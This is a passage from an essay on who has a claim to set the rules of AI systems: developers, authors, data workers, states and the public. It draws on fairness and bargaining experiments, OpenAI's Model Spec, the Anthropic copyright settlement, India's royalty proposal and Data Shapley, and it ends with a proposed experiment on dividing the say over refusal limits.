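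The game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. Hunter-gatherers share meat largely because the others will punish anyone who does not. In some of these societies, a person may take part of someone else's food if she thinks he has more than his fair share, and he cannot stop her if the rest of the group agrees with her. If judgments of fairness follow bargaining power, a theory that adds claims to a solution already based on power counts power twice.

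The Vienna experiment seems to contradict this, because the two students had equal power and even the losers thought an unequal division was fair. But Binmore argues that moral rules can operate in situations for which they are badly adapted. He compares this to a young jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz saw go through all the motions of taking a bath on a marble-topped table. The students may have brought to the laboratory a norm from ordinary working life, where people who perform better can often find another job and so have more power. Even if that explains where the norm came from, anyone predicting what two students will agree on still has to know the norm, because it can't be inferred from their power in the game.

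If norms follow power, they should weaken as people learn who holds power in a new situation. Gantner and Oexl's proposers became more ruthless over ten games when they did not need everyone's consent. Herrero and colleagues' groups instead chose the proportional rule more often with practice, but they had to coordinate to earn anything, and Binmore thinks that fairness norms exist to solve coordination problems. He means small, everyday ones, such as who goes through a door first or who gets a parking space, and he denies that our sense of fairness evolved for the major coordination problems of a nation state.

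## What developers, data providers, states and the public claim over AI

Deciding how a widely used AI system should behave is a coordination problem at least as large as those a nation state faces. The companies that build such systems, the people whose work goes into them, governments and the public all claim a say in it, on very different grounds.

### Who sets the limits

AI specifications can be formal or written in prose. David Dalrymple and co-authors describe the formal kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components. The world model describes the system's environment and how it changes. The safety specification is a property "that we wish an AI system to satisfy". The verifier provides a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system has this property if the world model is right.

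For a machine that doses insulin, the property might be that it gives a fatal dose less than once in ten million days of use. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin. A verifier can check whether the machine meets that limit, but the check can't determine who "we" are or whether one death in ten million days is acceptable.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the Model Spec, a prose document, as a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries within which users and businesses that build applications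 on its models can direct them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October revision, distinguishes defaults from hard rules that neither users nor businesses can override. For example, a user can generally get the model to make fun of him, but should not be able to get its help with a bomb. The hard rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text.

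The October revision left this arrangement essentially unchanged. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the same red lines in both. The Spec is still the only source of "root" instructions, which have the highest authority. However, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz reports an opinion that this makes little practical difference, but the change shows that OpenAI alone decides which limits are fixed.

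OpenAI justifies the hard rules by safety and law, and does not argue that it has earned the right to set them. It says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. It also names keeping its "license to operate" as a goal. These are reasons for having limits, but they do not explain why OpenAI should set them. In practice, OpenAI sets them because it owns and trains the models.

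### The grounds of each claim

Developers can base their claims on investment, ownership and legal responsibility. The researchers who designed a model have a claim of desert, since they did the work. The shareholders' claim is mostly an entitlement, because they paid for the model and own it. Like Nozick's heir, they need not have made any effort.

Responsibility is a reason for control separate from desert and entitlement. A company that is legally liable for harm its model causes needs enough control over the model to prevent that harm. This is a good argument for letting OpenAI forbid its models from helping people make bombs. It doesn't justify giving OpenAI special authority over how a model should discuss religion, because the company faces little liability for that in most countries.

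Authors have two claims that are easy to confuse. One is a claim of desert, that their writing took effort and made the model better. The other is copyright, an entitlement they can sell or leave to their heirs.

Data workers, who label examples and rate a model's answers, did their work for the model, so their claim of desert is at least as strong as an author's. But their contracts usually entitle them only to a wage. In May 2024 nearly a hundred Kenyan data workers wrote an open letter to President Biden accusing American technology companies of exploiting them at work. They did not ask to decide how chatbots should behave.

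A state's jurisdiction entitles it to make rules within its borders, but many states have jurisdiction over the same model at once. Public funding gives a state an investor's claim, which the law sometimes turns into an entitlement. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, for example, the US government has a royalty-free licence to use inventions that its contractors make with federal research money. The act covers patentable inventions, so it gives the government no general right over a company's trained model. A government that restricts a model on national security grounds, because the model could help an attacker, is relying on what the model can do rather than on desert or entitlement. That argument is equally strong whether or not the state funded the model.

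Members of the public can claim a say over AI because they bear its risks. A person who never uses AI can still lose money to a fraudster who does. If people have a right not to bear such risks without their consent, their claim is an entitlement, although the law only partly recognises that right. Otherwise, it is a claim about fairness that rests on neither desert nor entitlement, like the simpler claim that everyone should count equally.

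The public and the data providers also overlap. Anyone who has posted a recipe or answered a stranger's question online may have contributed to a model's training, usually without knowing it.

### What Anthropic paid for

The largest test of the authors' claims so far is a class action against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, and it settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement comes to about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750.

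The payment is not a reward for contributing to Claude, though it looks like one. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that an earlier ruling allowed AI companies to train on books they had bought legally. The authors' remaining case was about piracy. Anthropic also states that it did not train any of its commercially released language models on the pirated collections. If that is right, the company paid for books that contributed nothing to its products.

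The settlement's rules also follow entitlement more closely than desert. A book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. An author who had worked just as hard on an unregistered book got nothing, though she kept her right to sue. Every qualifying book receives the same amount, whatever its reputation. Its author and publisher then divide the money by a default split or by their contract.

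The court looked most closely at work when it set the lawyers' fees. The lawyers had asked for 12.5 percent of the fund, or $187.5 million. The judge thought this would be a windfall for the hours they had spent, and instead multiplied the value of those hours, about $27 million. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the award at roughly $101.5 million, about 3.75 times that value. Two firms that the judge left out of the award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

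By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 works, or 91.3 percent. Only 350 valid opt-out requests arrived in time, covering 1,802 works. The court took this as an overwhelmingly favourable response. But an author who thought $3,000 far too little could get more only by suing separately at her own expense, and she might lose. Like a responder who takes a low offer, she may have accepted the payment because it was better than her alternative, not because she thought it fair.

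Some authors also wanted a say over the models. In their objections, they asked for new licensing schemes, for Claude to cite its sources, for an end to training on scanned books, and for the deletion of models. The court overruled these objections because they went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. It did not decide whether authors should have such a say, because its task was only to judge whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and adequate.

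The authors did get some control over their own books. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies, and the authors can still sue over anything its models produce and over its future conduct. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first settlement payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026 and would cover about 70 percent of each award. The rest will follow after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

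### India's proposal: royalties without a veto

A government committee in India went further towards paying for contribution itself. Its working paper of December 2025 proposed giving AI companies a legal right to train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access, in exchange for paying rightsholders a share of their revenue. Rightsholders could not opt out, and companies would owe royalties only once they had commercialised their systems (IP Helpdesk, 2025). A new central body would collect the money, and rightsholders would have to register their works to receive any, according to Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025).

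Copyright normally lets an owner refuse permission to use her work, and she can charge for it because she can refuse. The Indian proposal would let her collect payment but not refuse. An author who objects to AI on principle could not stop the use of her work and would receive a payment she does not want.

An equal division among so many registrants would also leave each with a negligible sum, researchers at an Indian law school argue in the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. If companies paid $100 million a year and ten million people registered, each would get $10. Payments could instead depend on the value of each work, but the researchers expect any such valuation to be highly subjective and probably unfair. They also note that Indian copyright law applies only within India, so a company could avoid the royalty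 by training its models abroad.

This last objection limits what any single state can do with its jurisdiction. India could make the royalty a condition for selling AI services to Indians, which would be harder to avoid than a tax on training. But India would then be claiming a right to regulate a market, and that claim would be less closely tied to copying.

The case for the proposal has since weakened. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, which ANI accuses of using its articles for training without permission. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally classed the training as fair dealing, a use that needs no permission. The ruling leaves open the possibility that companies sometimes need a licence.

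The judge also reasoned, on practical grounds, that developing a language model would not be economically viable if it required licences from many sources, and that an order would hurt the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying. Neither reason depends on how much ANI's journalists had contributed. The court weighed the journalists' claim against the interests of the public and of India's own developers, and for now ruled against the journalists.

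The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still had not prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Asking writers and the public

In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, 90 percent of respondents said that authors should receive compensation when companies use their work to train AI. The respondents stood to receive this money, so the figure is better evidence of how strongly writers feel entitled to payment than of what people in general think fair. Spectators who have not written books, like those in Almås and colleagues' experiments, would be better judges. It would also be useful to ask them how much authors should get, because someone who favours payment may have $10 in mind, or $3,000.

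Researchers have asked the public about AI's behaviour rather than about money. The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic had been training its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what such a list should contain. According to *C3AI* (2025), participants proposed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the result.

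*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that a model trained on the public's principles did at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own. This weakens the argument that only a developer's experts can write workable rules, although Anthropic's staff still did the training.

Every participant had the same standing, regardless of their contribution to AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the concern that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose also apply to everyone else. The selection favoured statements with support from different opinion groups, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a small minority with an unusual need may not form a group at all.

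The public also had less power than the word "constitution" suggests. Huang and colleagues record that four of the researchers turned the participants' input into the final principles. Anthropic decided whether to hold the exercise and what to do with the result. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the models' constitution.

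OpenAI likewise reports that it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, some of it from organised attempts to gather democratic input. But its own staff give final approval. Both companies accept suggestions from the public but can ignore them.

### Measuring what data contributes

Paying contributors in proportion to what they contributed requires a way to measure it. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed one in *Data Shapley* (2019), which applies an idea that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that the sources of data join a project one at a time, in random order. Each source gets credit for the improvement it brings when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. For source i among n sources, the formula is

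φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

The sum covers every set S of the other sources. V(S) is how well a model performs when trained on S alone, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

Suppose a company trains a model on two interchangeable dictionaries and a book of poems. The model earns $60 if it has learned from either dictionary, and the second dictionary adds nothing. The poems add $30 in every case. The obvious way to measure a contribution is to remove each source and see what the company loses, but this gives an odd result:

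| Source | Loss if the company removes it | Shapley value | Shapley value if the owner of A adds a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | $0 | $30 | $40 for both copies |
| Dictionary B | $0 | $30 | $20 |
| Poems | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Removing either dictionary alone doesn't change the income, so by this test neither contributes anything, although together they account for $60, two-thirds of the total. Under the Shapley value, each dictionary gets half of the $60, because each is equally likely to be added first. Shapley values always add up to the total, useless data gets nothing, and interchangeable sources get equal shares.

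In the last column, the owner of dictionary A gains $10 at her rival's expense by submitting the same book twice. The proportional rule for bankruptcies does not have this weakness. A body that paid by Shapley value would have to look for duplicates, and lightly reworded ones would be hard to find.

So far the company has received nothing. If it counts as a participant that no one can replace, it gets $55 of the $90, each dictionary gets $10 and the poems get $15. With 99 interchangeable dictionaries, the company would get 99 percent of the $60 that they make possible. If the owners of those dictionaries licensed them only as a group, the company's share would fall to half. A contributor's value by this measure therefore depends on how easily others can replace her. That is closer to bargaining power than to desert.

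The calculation also takes a great deal of computing. Twenty sources form more than a million sets, and each would require training a new model. The Anthropic settlement covers nearly half a million books. Ghorbani and Zou use shortcuts, such as sampling some of the orders and stopping when more data no longer makes much difference. Such estimates may be good enough for dividing money between a few large archives, but they are much less convincing as a reason to pay one novelist $12 and another $9.

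Someone must also choose V. If it measures how well a model writes computer code, novelists get almost nothing, and if it measures the quality of the model's prose, programmers do badly. Even a perfect measure of contribution would not settle what people deserve. A manual that took a week to write may improve a model more than a novel that took ten years. Under Konow's accountability principle, the novelist's effort should count, while a libertarian in Cappelen and colleagues' sense would count only the result.

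In *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), Jin Kim and colleagues found that participants paid workers less when the workers had used AI tools, because they thought those workers deserved less credit. The effect also appeared with real money and real freelance workers. It was weaker when a contract made a pay cut harder to justify, so an entitlement partly protected workers whose desert people doubted. Participants set only the worker's pay, so we can't tell from their choices whether they thought the rest belonged to the company that made the tool, the writers whose work went into it, or the employer who kept the money.

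### Should contributors have more say?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the safety of advanced AI, argued against giving programmers any such privilege in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should give their wishes no more weight than anyone else's. It should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured further together, and only where people's wishes would then agree.

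Yudkowsky thought that programmers who built their own values into such an AI would hijack humankind's destiny and make their moral mistakes impossible to correct. Programmers in ancient Athens would probably have built in slavery, and today's programmers may have blind spots too. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If influence depends on contribution, every company and government has a reason to contribute first and most, and a rushed project is likely to be careless.

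The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar position in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his common good principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One of his reasons is that everyone would bear the risk, so everyone should share in the gains.

Bostrom's principle leaves room for contributors to make money. He suggests that a company could pay profits to its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that to everyone. Investors could then become extremely rich without gaining any right to decide what the AI does. Bostrom also considers "incentive wrapping", which means building into an AI's goals a reward for people who helped bring about a good outcome. The reward is meant to encourage people to help, a reason that would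 apply even if they deserved nothing.

Both authors had in mind a machine that could permanently settle humanity's future. OpenAI can revise the Model Spec, and a user who dislikes it can switch to another company's model, so the argument about hijacking is weaker for a chatbot than for a superintelligence. The argument becomes stronger as AI systems grow more powerful and their effects become harder to avoid.

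The case for contributors starts with people whose work was used without their permission. If benefiting everyone equally were all that mattered, a company could take any book as long as it shared the proceeds with the whole world. The author would get the same as someone who had written nothing, even though the product used years of her work. Most spectators in Almås and colleagues' studies rewarded the more productive worker, and they would probably object to this. Equal sharing also gives people little reason to keep producing the careful work that models learn from.

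These arguments support payment and control over one's own work much better than they support control over an AI's behaviour in general. A novelist has good reason to demand that a model not sell imitations under her name, because those imitations affect her reputation and income. It is harder to see why her novels should give her a larger say in how the model answers a stranger's question about his chest pain.

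A defender of contributors might reply that shareholders receive both money and votes in proportion to what they put in. But shareholders vote on how to run their own company, and the law limits what it may do to outsiders. The hard rules in an AI specification mostly concern outsiders, such as the people a bomb would kill. Waldron's doubt that one person's labour can impose duties on everybody else is strongest here, because the stranger with chest pain never agreed that writing novels or financing a data centre should count.

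Developers can still argue for a larger say on other grounds. They know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and they may have to pay for the damage. Both are good reasons to let them write the first draft of a safety rule and tighten it when they discover a danger. These are weaker reasons to let a developer relax a rule on its own, because the company would save the cost of complying while other people bore much of the risk.

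## What the experiments suggest for a bargain over an AI specification

An experiment could test whether people would give a developer a larger say because it built the model. Participants would earn a claim through work or investment and then bargain over a rule for an AI system. No published experiment appears to have done this, although a few come close.

### The nearest experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people for a game about harvesting trees with help from an AI assistant. Some players had fields full of trees and others had poor ones. Each participant chose whether the assistant would help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which favoured the players with the best fields. In most of the studies, participants chose to help the worst-off more often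 when they didn't yet know which field was theirs.

The experimenters then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the largest study of the basic game, some participants who had picked the rule that favored the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the rule, compared with 30 percent of those who had known it. But chance assigned the fields, so no one had earned theirs, and each participant decided alone, without bargaining, for a group whose other members were really computer programs. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future research could study an AI system that one of the parties "owns".

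In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide AI safety budgets between four priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of ten when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy. Nobody had a claim to a larger say, and the other members of the discussion were AI agents.

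Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI*, made the AI the opponent in a bargaining game rather than the subject of the bargain. *Bargaining Over Bias* proposes that stakeholders negotiate how unfair an AI system may be, a limit that designers almost always set alone, but it tests the idea on 20 simulated stakeholders rather than people. Any prediction about how earned claims would affect a bargain over an AI specification is therefore an inference from experiments in which people divided money.

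### A limit on dangerous answers

Suppose a developer and the public must agree on how a model handles requests about dangerous chemicals when the sender could be a student or a poisoner. Let x be the share of these requests that the model refuses. In the simplest version, the developer's payoff is 1 − x, the public's is x, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

If the developer has bargaining weight α, the asymmetric Nash solution maximises (1 − x)^α x^(1−α), which gives x = 1 − α. So x is 1/2 with equal weights and 1/3 with weights of two to one in the developer's favour.

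The developer might justify the second result by claiming to have contributed twice as much as everyone else. A public that cared only about its payoff would accept, because a third is better than nothing, but it would accept x = 1/10 for the same reason. The experiments on earned claims better indicate where real people might settle. In Vienna, winners with an announced claim of two to one got 60.5 percent on average, which corresponds to a limit of about 0.40. In Maastricht, where pairs knew only who had done better, the better performers got 55 percent, which corresponds to 0.45. There is no agreed figure for what a developer contributes, so its position is closer to that of the better performers in Maastricht. If the results carry over at all, a claim of contribution would probably move the limit from 0.50 to between 0.40 and 0.45.

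The public might still accept a third if the developer insisted on it. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, a person who thinks half is fair rejects a third only if her weight on fairness exceeds 12, and the average estimates they cite for that weight are 6.0 and 7.7. If she thinks the public should get 60 percent, she rejects a third at a weight of only 4.7. Whether the public would accept therefore depends heavily on what share it thinks it is due before anyone mentions contributions.

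Surveys suggest that on safety this may be more than half. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They preferred governments to technology firms as regulators by only about a quarter of that margin, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Neither survey included a question about whether building a system should earn anyone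 a larger say, so the results show only the public's possible starting position.

### Four predictions

If everyone can see who contributed what, claims should move the limit further from the middle. In Maastricht, equal splits became rare once pairs knew who had done better. Which way the limit moves would depend on which contributions people see. A developer can easily publish what it spent on computers and keep the sources of its training data secret. Karagözoğlu and Riedl warn that bargainers might manipulate each other's sense of entitlement through the information they release. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 81 percent of 252 artists wanted developers to disclose in detail which images they train on. Such disclosure would strengthen the artists' claims relative to the developer's.

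A public that thinks a developer earned its position should also concede more than one that attributes it to luck or seizure. This prediction rests on Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers, who split the money evenly less often after winning a contest and being told that they had earned the right. It is the least secure of the four, since Demiral and Mollerstrom could not reproduce the effect of an earned role on ultimatum offers. The announcement may have caused much of Hoffman and Spitzer's effect. Outside the laboratory, a court or legislature would have to make such an announcement, and a ruling that a company had trained its model lawfully might win more concessions than the company's own account of how hard its engineers worked.

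Conflicting claims should slow the bargaining. In Vienna, pairs whose views of a fair share conflicted took much longer to agree. In Maastricht, Karagözoğlu and Riedl scored how far and how early each pair conceded. When the quiz alone determined the budget, telling both members of a pair which of them had done better cut the average concession score from 493 to 213. Most pairs in both cities still settled, so conflicting claims seem more likely to delay agreement than to prevent it.

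People who agree that merit should count will probably still disagree about which contributions count, as Cappelen and colleagues' liberal egalitarians and libertarians did over A and B's 1,000 kroner. Karagözoğlu and Riedl mention a real dispute from 2008, in which a voice actor in *Grand Theft Auto IV* and the company that owned the game disagreed about how much of its success came from the human performance and how much from the art director's conception.

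The choice of measure matters more when the contributions are of different kinds. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model, its staff work a million hours on it, and unpaid writers spent ten million hours on the text it learned from. If contributions are measured by money spent on the project, the company contributed everything and a proportional rule would set x at 0. If they are measured in hours, the writers contributed ten-elevenths, and the same rule would set x at 0.91 if the writers side with the public.

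### How a specification differs from a sum of money

A sensible AI model would refuse the riskiest requests first, so its first refusals would prevent much more harm than its last. Limits on an AI system therefore rarely work like a division of ten dollars, where each dollar that one person gives up goes to the other. Suppose the danger falls steadily from the riskiest request to the safest, which is harmless. Refusing a share x of requests then prevents 2x − x² of the harm. If that is the public's payoff, equal weights for the public and the developer give x = 0.42 and prevent 67 percent of the harm. Weights of two to one in the developer's favor give x = 0.29, which still prevents half.

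The public should therefore concede to a developer's claim more readily than the simple example implies, because it loses less by conceding. But equality no longer determines a single limit. Refusing half the requests gives x = 0.50, the Nash solution with equal weights gives 0.42, and equal payoffs give 0.38. The parties could argue for a long time over these figures even if neither had contributed anything.

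Some limits also allow no intermediate option. For example, a company either publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or keeps them private. A claim that would shift a division of money by five percentage points must either settle such a question entirely or have no effect, which makes deadlock more likely. The parties may avoid deadlock by trading one rule for another, such as a strict rule on weapons for a looser one on jokes.

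Anthis and colleagues first had AI agents, representing simulated people, draft policies in words. The agents agreed at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The agents kept disagreeing only after the researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget. Negotiators might likewise agree quickly on a prose specification, then discover conflicts that cause delays when somebody has to apply it.

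Control of the model matters more than any of this. In the simple example, both parties get nothing without an agreement, but a developer that already runs its model can keep running it. Suppose it has set x at 0.2. Its payoff is 0.8 and the public's is 0.2, and no other limit would make both better off, so there is nothing to bargain about. The public gains some leverage if it can threaten the developer with lawsuits, boycotts or new laws. If a dispute would reduce the developer's payoff by 0.3, equal weights give x = 0.35, and giving the developer twice the public's weight gives x = 0.30. The extra weight for the developer's claim then lowers the limit by 0.05, compared with 0.17 when both parties start from nothing.

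Control should therefore weaken the effect of visible contributions, whoever made them. Gantner and Oexl tested whether people respect entitlements because they want to or because they lack the power to do otherwise. Only a minority of their participants respected them throughout. Delay also hurts the two sides unequally, because the developer's own limit stays in force while they argue. The prediction that an earned position wins concessions matters more in one respect, because a public that thinks a developer seized its position has more reason to bear the cost of a lawsuit or a campaign for new laws.

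Many of the people whom an AI system affects contributed nothing to it or cannot take part in the bargain. Some are children, and others have never heard of the company. In most of the bargaining experiments, all the parties had helped to produce the money or had at least taken the quiz. Where some parties are absent, claims of contribution will probably move agreements further in the contributors' favour, since the absent parties cannot resist. In *Other-regarding Preferences in Dynamic Bargaining*, Schwaninger (2022) had two people bargain over money that they could share with a powerless third. Fairness between the two bargainers mattered more than fairness towards the third person. Agreement may even come faster when some parties are absent, because there are fewer conflicting claims.

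AI agents could speak for absent people, but their influence would depend on their instructions. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative moved the final budget closer to the wishes of the people they represented. A company with time to refine its agent's instructions could gain influence unrelated to its contribution.

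The harms of a loose limit may also fall on people outside the bargain, such as a poisoner's victim. Experiments have found that people give fairness more weight when dividing losses than when dividing gains. If this carries over, people who bear the risk will concede less to an earned position than laboratory partners did over money. Bargainers may be less careful about risks to others. *Bargaining Over Bias* reports that its best procedure raised "social welfare" by about 60 percent, but it defines welfare as the negotiating stakeholders' satisfaction, which is separate from what happens to the groups the system affects.

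### Three ways to divide the say

A specification could give each party an equal weight, or weights in proportion to contribution. Or it could give everyone an equal say over safety limits and reward contributions separately with money. In the version of the example where the model refuses the riskiest requests first, the results could look like this:

| Design | x | Payment to the developer | Developer's total | Public's total |
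|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.42 | none | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Two-to-one weights by contribution | 0.29 | none | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Equal say, separate payment | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

If the parties can pay each other, both can gain from choosing the limit with the largest total payoff, as in the Coase theorem. Here that limit is x = 0.50. If the public then pays the developer 0.21, the developer gets as much as it would from weights of two to one, and the public is better off. The calculation assumes that one can measure the developer's lost business and the public's safety on the same scale, which is doubtful when the harm is a death. It also assumes that the developer trusts the public to pay.

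Equal weights are the simplest to defend, but they give contributors nothing for their work, and many people would object to that.

Weighting parties by contribution meets the objection but creates a dispute over what to count. The best argument for it is that people contribute more when they get something back. In an experiment in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), groups of four put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before the players shared it out. When they shared it equally, each player got back only 0.4 coins for every coin they gave, and contributions fell over time. Contributions rose when each player's return was based on the amount they had put in. When returns instead depended on how much players gave relative to their means, the poorer players gave more but the richest did not. These players were contributing for money, however, so money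 may be enough to encourage contributions, and the experiment gives no reason to reward contributors with votes on safety.

Separate payment also requires somebody to decide how to divide the money. Much of it would presumably go to writers, artists and data workers, since customers already pay the developer. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators, one of whom supplies better data. Equal payment can leave the creator with better data worse off than the other, because her participation costs are higher. If her data improves the AI three times as much and the creators share $100, payment by quality gives her $75 instead of $50, without changing the creators' total or the company's profit.

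Some contributors do not want money. Only about a third of the artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* chose a fee or a share of revenue as fair compensation, while 22 percent wanted no payment but did not want their work used for profit. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), people rated credit and control as more important when sharing their expertise with an AI system than with a person. A payment scheme may need to let contributors withdraw their work or receive credit for it, though neither option would give them extra say over how a model answers questions about poisons.

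On present evidence, separate payment looks the most promising of the three, because the experiments show that people recognise earned claims to money, but not that they recognise earned claims to set the risks others face. This is an inference that an experiment could overturn.

### An experiment to compare them

Groups of four could run a small AI service for real money. One person, the developer, tests the assistant, and another writes the examples it learns from. A third only uses it. The fourth is an outsider who has no part in the decision but loses money whenever the assistant answers a dangerous request.

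After ten minutes of discussion, each of the first three proposes how many of 100 doubtful requests the assistant should refuse. The computer picks one proposal, and if either of the other two rejects it, all three earn nothing from the service. Under equal weights, the computer is equally likely to pick any proposal. Under contribution weights, the chance that it picks a person's proposal increases with how much that person produced. Under separate payment, the chances are equal, and each person gets a bonus based on how much they produced.

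Unequal weights could matter even if nobody thought they were earned. Two further conditions would therefore assign the same unequal chances and the same unequal bonuses by lottery. Every participant would also state in advance the loosest limit she would accept, as students in Kahneman and colleagues' experiment did with dollar amounts. The instructions should describe the limits in ordinary language. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced their descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", choosing without knowing one's field no longer had a detectable effect.

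Failed bargains are rare, so the experiment would have to be fairly large. About 75 groups per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in failure rates as large as the one between the Vienna pairs and the Maastricht pairs who knew the ranking. The five conditions would then need about 1,500 people. To test the effect of control, the experimenters could repeat all five conditions but let the developer's own limit stand after a rejection.

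If people accept looser limits when unequal chances follow contribution than when they follow a lottery, claims based on contribution carry over from money to rules, and weighting by contribution becomes easier to defend. If they accept unequal bonuses but reject unequal chances, the case for separate payment is stronger. Separate payment would fail by its own standard if the developers and writers rejected agreements that paid them for their work but gave them no larger say. The experimenters would have to count the outsider's losses separately, because the other three could all be satisfied with a limit that imposes losses on the outsider.
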